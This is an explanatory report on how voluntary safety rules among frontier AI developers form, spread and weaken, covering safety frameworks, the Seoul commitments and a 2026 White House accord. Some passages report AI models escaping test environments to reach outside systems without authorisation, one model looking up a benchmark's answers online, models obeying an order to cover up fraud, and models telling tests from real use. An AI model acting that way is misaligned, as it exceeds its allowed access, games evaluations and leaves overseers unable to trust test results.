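# Self-governance norms for AI developers and the risk that they settle at the lowest common denominator

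## What self-governance norms are and how they can end up weak

Self-governance in artificial intelligence (AI) means that a company, or a group of companies, sets rules for its own conduct and applies them itself. The rules are published safety policies, joint pledges and shared practices that may be unwritten. They matter most for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models that are among the most capable of the day or close to it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, found that most efforts to manage AI risk remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to make some practices legal requirements.

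Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the latest joint pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. The signatories agreed to put internal controls on their models and to have an internal team, an external auditor and a board committee check on them. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that President Trump called it morally binding.

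Rules of this kind can end up weak in two ways, which people often confuse. Companies may agree on very little from the start, because each of them has to accept the text. Or they may hold a good standard for a while and then lower it because their rivals have lowered theirs.

### The basic terms

Companies write their own rules partly because legislatures are slow. Wong, in *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight*, argues that self-regulation is fast and draws on technical knowledge, but leaves the public out and lets the largest firms lead. A common example is the frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on which safeguards it will apply once its models reach certain dangerous capabilities. The developer writes the policy, tests its own models against it and decides what the results mean. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls such arrangements self-referential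 for this reason, and adds that under them no institution can compel a developer to delay or withdraw a model.

A norm is a practice that companies follow partly because they expect their peers to follow it and to disapprove of those that do not. For instance, when a frontier developer releases a major model, it usually publishes a report, often called a "system card", on what the model can do and where it fails. A developer that skipped the report could expect complaints from researchers and from competitors that had published their own.

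A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company that carries no legal penalty of its own if the company breaks it. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records promises by seven companies, including a promise to test the security of AI systems before release, partly with the help of independent experts.

The minimum standard is the least demanding practice that still counts as meeting a norm. The Accord's signatories have promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A company could therefore meet its commitment by signing a contract on the last day, even if the findings took another year.

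Leading practice is the most demanding practice that any developer follows. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside reviewers grade nine companies. The index singles out Anthropic for publishing both the document that describes how its models should behave and the standing instructions it gives them when they are in use.

The leading companies can be far ahead of the rest. The Future of Life Institute's grades range from B+ to D- for information sharing and from B- to F for safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' published frameworks on how they assign responsibility for risk within the company. Anthropic scored 49%, OpenAI 35%, Microsoft 25% and Amazon 21%.

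Both sets of scores call for caution. The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its worries, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted. Its grades also rest largely on what companies disclose. The framework comparison has the same limit, since a company's practices may be stricter or looser than its public promises. The scores are better evidence of a wide gap in what companies commit to than of a gap in what they do.

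### Secure, legal and safe

Security, one of the three things the norms cover, means protecting model weights and systems from theft and misuse. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has, for most purposes, the model. In 2023 the seven companies promised to invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders who might leak unreleased weights, and to make it easier for outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) defines a secure system as one with limited potential for misuse or subversion. By that definition, a developer that guards its weights perfectly can still fail on security if customers can easily use the model to commit crimes.

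The US research organisation RAND lists four elements that make companies comply with security rules in practice: leadership with the capacity to act, clear requirements, verification and enforcement. A company can set the requirements in its own security policy, but it is much harder for it to provide outside verification and enforcement alone.

"Legal" also has two parts. A developer should stay within existing law while building a model, for example when gathering personal data for training, and should build models that do not break the law themselves. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on someone's behalf) should refuse illegal actions even when these would benefit that person.

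Companies have not converged on that second half. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested AI models ten times each on a scenario in which a company's chief executive instructs an AI agent to help cover up fraud and violent crime. Two of Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 refused every time. Amazon's Nova 2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 obeyed every time. DeepSeek v3.2 refused once, and xAI's Grok-4 obeyed in half of its runs. The results show that refusing a plainly illegal order was not yet a common norm in early 2026, but they are a poor guide to how today's models behave, because they cover only one scenario and the leading developers have since released newer models.

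Obeying existing law would not be enough, because legislators wrote it for people and human organisations. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) argues that some acts that are harmless when a person does them are damaging when AI systems do them at great speed or scale. For example, large numbers of trading agents could learn to get around the rules against market manipulation.

"Safe" means testing models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, and limiting any that the tests find. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out, from pre-release tests, that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. Bengio and colleagues also warn that such testing has become less reliable, because models more often distinguish a test from real use.

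One incident can fall under all three headings. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got out of a test environment onto the internet and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. The models did something dangerous that their developer had not intended, the test environment failed to contain them, and a person who did the same could face prosecution in many countries.

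The division still matters because a company's self-interest does not support the three equally. Theft of a model's weights hurts the company that trained it, so even a purely selfish developer will spend something on security. But much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on people who never bought it, and Askell and colleagues expect companies to underinvest in preventing such harm unless law or some other pressure makes them pay for it. Self-interest alone will probably do more to maintain the minimum standard for guarding weights than the one for testing dangerous capabilities.

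### A weak agreement and a race to the bottom

A lowest common denominator is a minimum standard set at what the least willing party to an agreement will accept. The idea has a long history in the study of treaties. Hovi and Sprinz, in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, trace it to the political scientist Arild Underdal, who argued that when every significant party must consent, joint action goes no further than the least enthusiastic party will allow.

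In a race to the bottom, each company lowers its standards because its rivals do, or because it expects them to. The companies don't have to agree to do this. If one developer spends less on safety to release sooner, the others fall behind and have a reason to make the same cut.

A joint rule can be weak even if no company lowers its standards. Suppose three developers let outside experts test each new model before release. Company A allows 30 days, B allows 20 and C allows 3. They decide to write a joint rule setting a minimum testing period, which takes effect only if all three accept it. C will accept no more than 5 days, so the minimum is set at 5. That is weak compared with what A already does, but no company has cut its testing, and C has added two days.

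Now suppose the three developers never discuss how long to test, and each starts with 30 days of testing. C cuts its testing to 20 days to reach customers first. A and B lose sales and cut theirs to 10 days. C then cuts to 5 and the others follow, so testing time has fallen by five-sixths without any agreement.

Norms can also weaken without a weak joint agreement, when companies loosen their own commitments. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Some of them made the pause depend on what competitors do. It is harder to establish whether competition caused these changes, because a company that wants to drop a burdensome promise for other reasons can also blame its rivals.

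Companies can also follow an agreement fully and still compete on whatever it leaves out. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three competing developers who get through a period of very rapid AI progress in 18 months. With a common rule on research effort, the same period would take 69 months. The Accord does not slow the race in the model, because each company can still choose how much of its effort goes into research. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, and the signatories never promised to slow down, but the reasoning is sound within those limits.

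The two problems call for different remedies. If the problem is a weak agreement, letting the willing companies go ahead without the reluctant one may help. In a race, that could make things worse, because the others fear losing to the company that stays out.

### When a low minimum pulls down the leaders

A low minimum standard does not by itself lower leading practice. In the example, Company A has the same reasons to test for 30 days as it had before the joint rule. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes voluntary governance as formalising what willing companies already do, which produces a minimum standard that binds only those who sign. Such a standard can still improve the companies with the weakest practices. The July index found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and under the Accord the company has promised to form one by the end of the year.

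A low minimum can still weaken practices that exceed it, for example by displacing a stronger rule. Legislators may drop a bill after an industry makes a pledge, and a developer that was preparing for the bill then loses a reason to continue. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, wrote that the Accord makes self-regulation Washington's formal response to a run of AI safety failures. That looks like displacement, but proving it would require showing that Congress or an agency would otherwise have acted, and the Accord's text leaves room for later laws. The Accord did not displace President Biden's 2023 order, which required companies to share safety test results with the government, because President Trump had already scrapped that order on his first day back in office (CGTN, 2026).

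The same problem can also develop more slowly. Wong warns that governments may copy an industry's rules into law, along with their weaknesses. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* explains that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already require frontier developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. This makes the companies' own rules legally binding, which helps enforcement but is risky if the rules are weak.

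A joint standard also gives all its members the same label. Anthropic had the highest overall grade in the July index, a C+, and xAI had a failing grade, yet both can now call themselves signatories of the Accord. Askell and colleagues argue that buyers who cannot judge how risky an AI system is cannot pay more for a safer one. If the label is all that buyers see, Company A earns nothing from its extra 25 days of testing, while Company C is a free rider that benefits from the standard's reputation with little effort. This argument comes from the economics of product safety and is not backed by sales data. Public rankings reduce the effect to the extent that buyers read them.

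Finally, courts may treat the minimum as sufficient care. When someone sues a developer for negligence, the court has to decide whether the developer took reasonable precautions, and it can consider common industry practice. If meeting the minimum were always enough for the developer to win, doing more would bring no additional legal protection.

### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the first international AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England, focused on safety, while the 2026 summit in New Delhi emphasized voluntary measures. US policy also moved from a focus on safety toward voluntary measures.

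| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House |
| Late 2023 | President Biden orders developers to share safety test results; 28 signatories back the Bletchley Declaration |
| May 2024 | Companies make further voluntary commitments at the Seoul summit |
| January 2025 | President Trump scraps the Biden order |
| During 2025 | Twelve companies publish or update frontier safety frameworks |
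| February 2026 | The New Delhi Declaration stresses "industry-led voluntary measures" |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign the Accord |
| 3 December 2026 | The White House announces deadlines: an internal safety team and an external auditor by 31 December, and minimum internal standards for controls by 31 January 2027 |

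## How one company's practice becomes an industry norm

The frontier safety framework is the clearest case of a practice that spread from one AI developer to much of the industry. No company had one before September 2023, but twelve now do, and California, New York and the European Union have built rules on the practice. It spread in five steps: one developer published a policy, its closest rivals copied it, governments turned it into a joint pledge, standards writers described it in general terms, and legislators referred to it. Parts of the original policy can drop out at any step.

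### The first policy and its first copies

The White House commitments of July 2023 included red-teaming, in which experts attack a model to find dangerous behaviour. Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the text did not explain how the results would affect the decision to release the model. A company could find a serious danger and release the model anyway without breaking its commitments.

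METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed that year to close the gap by having developers state in advance what particular test results would oblige them to do. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to add stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. The policy grouped the safeguards into "AI Safety Levels". It defined the lower levels in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined, because Anthropic could not yet tell what such capable models would require.

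Anthropic (2026) says it made the policy public partly so that its own staff would treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model. It also hoped that rivals would introduce similar policies, and that these would become voluntary industry standards or inform laws. This is the company's own account, written two and a half years later to introduce a revision. Anthropic does not mention the commercial advantage, which is that a developer whose policy becomes the template has less to change when a binding rule takes effect.

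OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both kept the if-then structure but wrote their own thresholds, which made the policies hard to compare. In the versions in force in late 2025, Anthropic's threshold for weapons was a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use them. OpenAI's was meaningful help to novices, measured against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's depended on how much additional harm could be expected at a severe scale. Outsiders could not easily tell whether a model that crossed one of these thresholds would also cross the other two.

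### The Seoul commitments

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Only three of the sixteen had already published detailed policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). The others promised to publish theirs by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The governments got a result without passing a law, and the companies got official approval for policies they would write themselves.

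The full text, archived as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sets fairly demanding structural requirements. Each company must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable and explain how it will keep risks below them. If it cannot, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". But each company chooses its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate". It may change its approach if it publicly explains why, and it may withhold commercially sensitive details if it judges that publishing them would do more harm than good. Sixteen very different companies could sign the same text largely because it left the hardest decisions to each of them.

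Four more companies later joined the original sixteen signatories, making twenty. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, has twelve published frameworks, ten of them from the original sixteen. Six companies have signed without publishing a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM has only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung has published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, counted eleven companies that had followed Anthropic by early 2026.

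OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety in November 2026 and promised shutdown mechanisms. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the French group CeSIA's objection that the call lacks enforcement power. In early December several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, agreed to ten "Dumfries House Principles" drafted by the Ditchley Foundation, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Mistral has joined two pledges but is still on METR's list of companies without a framework, which suggests that signing a pledge is easier than acting on it.

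### Which parts of the framework spread

In December 2025 METR updated its comparison and looked for nine elements in the twelve frameworks.

| Element | Frameworks that include it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | none |
| Internal and external accountability | 12 | none |
| A plan for updating the policy | 12 | none |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
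| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

Six companies have all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates. Cohere has four. Every company committed in writing to protecting its released models, setting up some oversight and revising the policy over time, but fewer said when they would stop work on a model.

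The last row matters because a threshold only has an effect if the tests can detect that a model has crossed it. A company that tests casually and finds little can keep every promise in its framework without ever having to act on one.

The frameworks also came to cover different dangers as the practice spread. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all address the risk that AI will automate AI research in their policies, but only three of the nine later adopters do (Amazon, Magic and Microsoft). Cohere's framework mostly covers other risks, such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination.

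METR recorded whether an element was present, which is a generous test. For example, xAI gets credit for capability thresholds, although its document only describes thresholds and metrics that the company "may utilize". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded the content and was much harsher, with overall scores from 8% to 34%.

### The Frontier Model Forum and the writing of standards

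A practice usually becomes a standard when an organisation describes it in terms that any company could apply. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, has done much of that work here. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it on 26 July 2023, five days after the White House commitments, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its *Membership* page lists those six companies but not Nvidia or xAI, which both signed the Accord.

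The Frontier Model Forum mainly writes guidance and passes on information. Its *Publications* page includes a brief on the components of safety frameworks from November 2024, one on thresholds from February 2025, and technical reports on outside assessments and cyber risks. The Forum also funds research through an AI Safety Fund. Its *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement the members signed in March 2025 to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. If one company discovers a new way around its model's safeguards, the others can check whether their own models have the same weakness.

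To join the Forum, a company must publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks, support outside research, commit to funding the Forum's work for at least three years, and show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release. The criteria do not set a level of danger at which a member must delay a release, and they mention no audits or penalties. A member that weakened its framework would have to justify the change to the other members, but the published criteria give the Forum no way to make it reverse the change.

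Forum members' frameworks are more complete than those of other companies. Five of the six contain all nine of METR's elements, and Amazon's contains eight. The six frameworks from non-members contain between four and nine, with an average of six. The Forum does not deserve all the credit for this difference, because it admits only companies that already take part in safety work, and most of its members are very large firms that can afford the staff to write a thorough policy.

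Like other voluntary rules, the Forum's guidance will probably stay close to what its members already do, and the next body may have the same problem. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarises press reports that the three companies plan to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. They modelled it on FINRA, the organisation through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. The authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. The companies first wanted it to have federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, and they are now going ahead without the government. Nobody has yet specified what enforcement powers the authority would have.

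Legislators have taken the last step by requiring frameworks. California's law requires large developers to describe their thresholds for catastrophic risk but lets them decide where to set them, the same freedom that made the Seoul text easy to sign.

### Does the case fit the norm life cycle?

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), by the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, sets out the best-known theory of how norms spread. The theory is about states but applies fairly well to companies, and it has three stages. In the first, emergence, "norm entrepreneurs" who believe in a new standard try to persuade others to adopt it. Once enough states have done so, the norm reaches a tipping point and the second stage, a cascade, begins. The remaining states join quickly, often because they care about their reputation and want to belong. In the final stage,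 internalisation, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it.

Finnemore and Sikkink observed that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before about a third of states have adopted it. They added that it matters which states adopt it, because some are so important to the norm's purpose that it cannot succeed without them.

The first stage fits. METR and Anthropic were norm entrepreneurs in the full sense, because they promoted the framework before anyone required it.

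The tipping point fits less well. Just before the Seoul summit, three of the sixteen future signatories (19%) had a policy, well below a third. Then all sixteen made the promise on the same day, and most of the frameworks came afterwards. Two governments organised the cascade, with a list of names and a deadline, so it did not build up from one company copying another. This spreads a practice faster, but it brings in companies that nobody has persuaded, which may be why so many of the later frameworks lack the demanding elements.

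Publishing a framework has become routine for the largest US developers, and the new laws will probably keep it so. Their willingness to be bound by one, and to stop when it requires them to, is much less settled. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, explains that the company's policy always contained language allowing it to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A company that had internalised the norm would follow it even if its rivals did not. When Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026, GovAI worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

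### Conviction, imitation or fear of regulation

Companies rarely admit that they adopted a safety policy because everyone else had one, so outsiders have to infer their motives from what they did and when.

Conviction best explains why a company would act early and accept real disadvantages. Anthropic adopted its framework before any pledge or law called for one, and in May 2025 it activated its level 3 safeguards, which include classifiers that block content related to chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says the framework pushed it to develop these safeguards. Some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers, so the copying has extended beyond written policies.

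Imitation explains more of what happened after Seoul. Most of the later adopters published frameworks only after joining a pledge, and several left out the elements that would have constrained them most. This is consistent with companies wanting to be seen to have a framework. But a smaller developer might also leave out plans for halting development because its models are far from the frontier and it has less reason to make them.

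The wish to avoid regulation is the hardest motive to establish. Ee and O'Brien thought in 2023 that the White House commitments could either become a basis for regulation or block it. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as US and European compliance deadlines approached. This looks more like preparing for regulation than avoiding it. The early plan for a federally supervised standards authority is also evidence against a simple wish to avoid regulation, although companies may welcome a regulator whose rules they expect to help write.

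Conviction probably started the practice, the Seoul pledge spread it, and the law is now doing more than either to improve the frameworks' content. If so, most frameworks would be thinner under voluntary adoption alone.

### Chinese developers

Nine of the twelve frameworks belong to US companies. The other three come from Cohere in Canada, G42, and Naver in South Korea. None of the twelve is from a Chinese company, which is a serious gap by Finnemore and Sikkink's second test. A norm against releasing catastrophically dangerous models cannot achieve much if the leading developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, do not follow it.

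In December 2024, China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance released a set of safety commitments with seventeen signatories, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent (AI Frontiers, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found them strikingly similar to the Seoul commitments, including in their language on red-teaming, transparency and internal structures for security. Zhipu, however, was the only Chinese company to sign at Seoul. The Chinese commitments are also wide in scope, with one covering bias and discrimination as well as uncontrollable behaviour in AI agents and robots (AGORA, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)*).

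The wording has spread further than the practice. Zhipu and 01.AI signed both sets of commitments, but METR lists them among the companies without a framework. The state has more influence over what happens next in China than in the United States. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported in early 2025 that national plans for technical standards refer explicitly to frontier AI safety. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese frontier developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority of their own. If that is right, a change in Chinese regulation would do more to spread frameworks there than another international pledge.

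Moonshot, a developer in Beijing, has nevertheless gone beyond general promises. In October 2026 it announced that it had deliberately limited the hacking ability of its new open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maier (2026) describes the method in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot noticed that the model got better at exploiting software flaws during training, even though nobody had set out to teach it to hack. The company traced the improvement to security material in two stages of training and removed that material from both, while keeping general coding tasks.

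Moonshot then compared the released version with one trained with the security material. In the test, a model receives a program, its source code and a short hint, and has to exploit a recently disclosed flaw to run code of its own choosing. The version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts and the released version solved 81%, so Moonshot gave up 9.5 percentage points on this measure of hacking ability. It seems to have lost little that customers would pay for, since the released version scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

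Moonshot's cut to Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills was modest. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3% of the same tasks, and DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Someone who wanted an open model to attack software could use DeepSeek's. Moonshot's restraint still made some difference, because without it the best score from either company's open models would have been almost five points higher.

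Moonshot's stated principle is that its open weights should not extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). This is consistent with tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, whose *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) puts the model level with one that Anthropic released in June, about five months before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. But the principle sets no fixed limit, so as closed models become better at hacking, it allows Moonshot to release more dangerous open ones.

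Moonshot had reasons besides conviction. In August, Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Government testers had also found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. A week before the announcement, China had proposed export controls on AI that generates malware.

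Moonshot's decision is not yet a norm. The company is at about the same stage of the life cycle as Anthropic was in September 2023, with a published principle that no other developer has adopted. Maier suggests that other developers could be asked to report the same comparison, with and without the security material. DeepSeek's next open release will be an early sign of whether anyone expects other developers to do so.

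## Why agreements among rivals settle near the least demanding member

Companies that write a joint rule need one another's consent, and this gives the most influence to the company that wants the least demanding rule. Suppose five AI developers, P, Q, R, S and T, are negotiating how thoroughly they must test new models. They score each proposal from 0 to 10 by how demanding it is. P will walk away from any proposal that scores above 2, Q above 4, R above 5, S above 7 and T above 9.

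If all five companies must agree, the standard is 2. Four of them would accept a 3, but P would refuse it. T's limit doesn't affect the result, which would be 2 whether that limit were 3 or 10. Raising P's limit by one point would raise the standard to 3 for everyone.

A majority vote gives 5, because R, S and T would vote for it and only S and T would vote for 6. If the companies leave P out and the other four must all agree, they get 4.

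| How the companies decide | Standard | Companies covered |
|---|---|---|
| All five must agree | 2 | 5 |
| A majority vote binds all five | 5 | 5 |
| P stays out and the other four must agree | 4 | 4 |
| P and Q stay out and the other three must agree | 5 | 3 |
| Only S and T take part | 7 | 2 |

The majority vote looks best only if P and Q stay after losing, because only then does it combine a fairly high standard with full coverage. A voluntary agreement cannot make them stay. They would leave, and the standard of 5 would cover three companies instead of five. For a majority rule to work, companies need a strong reason to stay, such as large customers that buy only from members or a law that makes membership compulsory.

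These limits also depend on what rivals do and what laws developers expect. S might accept 7 if every rival did the same, but only 5 if P stayed free to release models after a day of testing. Leaving P out would then lower the standard the others would sign. A credible threat of legislation raises the limits. If P expects a law that would impose a 6, an industry standard of 4 becomes more attractive.

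### Breadth and depth

Political scientists describe this choice as a trade-off between breadth and depth. Breadth is the number of parties to an agreement, and depth is how much the agreement changes what they do.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom set out the best-known argument about the depth of agreements in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They measured depth by how far an agreement makes the parties depart from what they would have done without it. Other scholars had noticed that states obey most of their treaties without much enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom thought the simpler explanation was that most treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway.

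Demanding agreements are harder to sustain. The more a rule requires a state to give up, the more the state gains by breaking it while the others obey, so the threatened punishment has to be heavier. Parties that cannot punish one another will tend to make undemanding agreements. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom considered the option of excluding the states most likely to break the rules, so that the rest could set and enforce a higher standard. They suggested that this might be why demanding agreements often have few members.

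By their definition, a stricter standard that leaves out the least demanding companies may not produce more total improvement. Suppose each of the five companies already works one point below its limit, so that P is at 1, Q at 3, R at 4, S at 6 and T at 8. The unanimous standard of 2 changes only P, by one point. If P stays out, the standard rises to 4 and changes only Q, by one point. If Q leaves as well, the standard rises to 5 and changes only R, by one point. A majority vote that actually bound everyone to 5 would raise P by four points, Q by two and R by one, or seven in total.

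The exact figures depend on where each company starts, but a demanding standard changes little among companies that already meet it, and much of the possible improvement would have to come from the companies that least want to join. A small, strict agreement can still be worth having if it stops its members from lowering their standards later.

This also makes a good compliance record weak evidence of success, since all five companies could fully meet a standard of 2 while their testing hardly improved.

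Downs, Rocke and Barsoom wrote about states, which have no government above them. Companies do have one, and it could punish violations, as a deeper agreement requires, but it may not want to.

### Wording that everyone can sign

Negotiators can avoid the choice between breadth and depth, at least on paper, by writing a text that each party can interpret in its own way. If the five companies promise "appropriate testing", P can take that to mean 2 and T can take it to mean 9. All five sign and none of them changes anything. P still gains the same public standing as T, and T can claim that the industry now agrees with it.

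A vaguely worded promise can still mean something, depending mostly on who interprets it. When an outsider does, the meaning becomes clearer over time. Courts, for example, have given content to "reasonable care" in negligence law, a term no more precise, by deciding one case after another. A company that interprets its own promise can leave the meaning as loose as it was on the day it signed.

Vague agreements can also be a first step. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer did not oblige any country to cut its output of a particular chemical. Two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which set cuts. But when they adopted the convention they had also agreed to keep negotiating a protocol, so they already had a way to make the general text precise.

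### Who signed the Accord, and who stayed out

The Accord, formally titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, is under 400 words long and has four substantive points, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026).

One of the signatories reportedly wrote the pledge. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began thinking about it at a White House state dinner the week before. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, adds that Zuckerberg pitched the idea at the dinner and then drafted the text. Gold relied on an unnamed source and Stan on press reports. If they are right, the companies had about a week to agree, which could explain why the text is so general even if no company refused stricter terms.

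President Trump signed the Accord with Zuckerberg, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. No company from outside the United States signed, so the Accord does not cover Mistral or the Chinese developers of open-weight models.

Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign, do not seem to fit the example, in which the company that stays out is the one that will accept least. By METR's count, their safety frameworks are more complete than those of xAI and Nvidia, which did sign. Microsoft and Amazon would probably have had no more trouble meeting the text than those two, so they likely had other reasons for staying out, perhaps the haste or who had drafted it.

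### Four layers and five deadlines

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reproduces most of the Accord's wording. It describes four "layers of controls and audits", each checking the one below.

"Robust internal controls" are at the bottom. Each company must monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are (whether they behave as their developers intend), during training and after release. The text lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as areas to watch. Companies must also stop their models from hacking or entering other systems "in unintended ways". This clause followed a run of security incidents in 2026.

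An internal team then checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" also assesses the controls. Both the people who run the controls and the people who check them report to an independent committee of the company's board.

The Accord set no dates for any of this. The companies agreed on dates in December, at a meeting with the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force. The White House then published the dates, which Stan lists.

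| Layer | Deadline | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026; "minimum internal standards" by 31 January 2027 | Which test results count as dangerous, and what it does about them |
| Internal checking team | In place by 31 December 2026 | How large the team is, and whether it can stop a release |
| External auditor | Hired by 31 December 2026 | Who does the audit, what they may see and when they finish |
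| Board committee | "Aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 | Which directors sit on it, and what follows from a bad report |

Each company writes its own internal standards, which are due in January, so by the end of that month there should be six minimum standards rather than one. The published schedule includes no step at which the government or anyone else compares or approves them. The Accord also includes a promise to meet on standards, but that promise does not commit anyone to agree.

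The wording on audits leaves a similar gap. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. Suppose a developer runs a filter that flags possible attempts to use its model for cyberattacks, and plans for its staff to read 1% of the flagged conversations. If the auditor confirmed that staff read 1%, the company would pass, because the Accord does not require the auditor to judge whether 1% is enough. A rival that planned to read half of its flagged conversations but read only 40% would do worse in its audit, despite being far more careful.

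Companies must hire an auditor a month before their minimum standards are due, so a company and its auditor may agree on the scope of the audit before either knows what it will measure.

Companies also choose and pay their own auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that the Accord needs rules for auditors, because without them careful auditors can lose business to careless ones. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also sees a loophole in the audits and asks who will audit the auditors. Both pieces come from people who sell assessments and could profit from stricter rules, but the worry is reasonable. If a lenient auditor and a strict one both satisfy the Accord, a company in a hurry has little reason to pay for the strict one.

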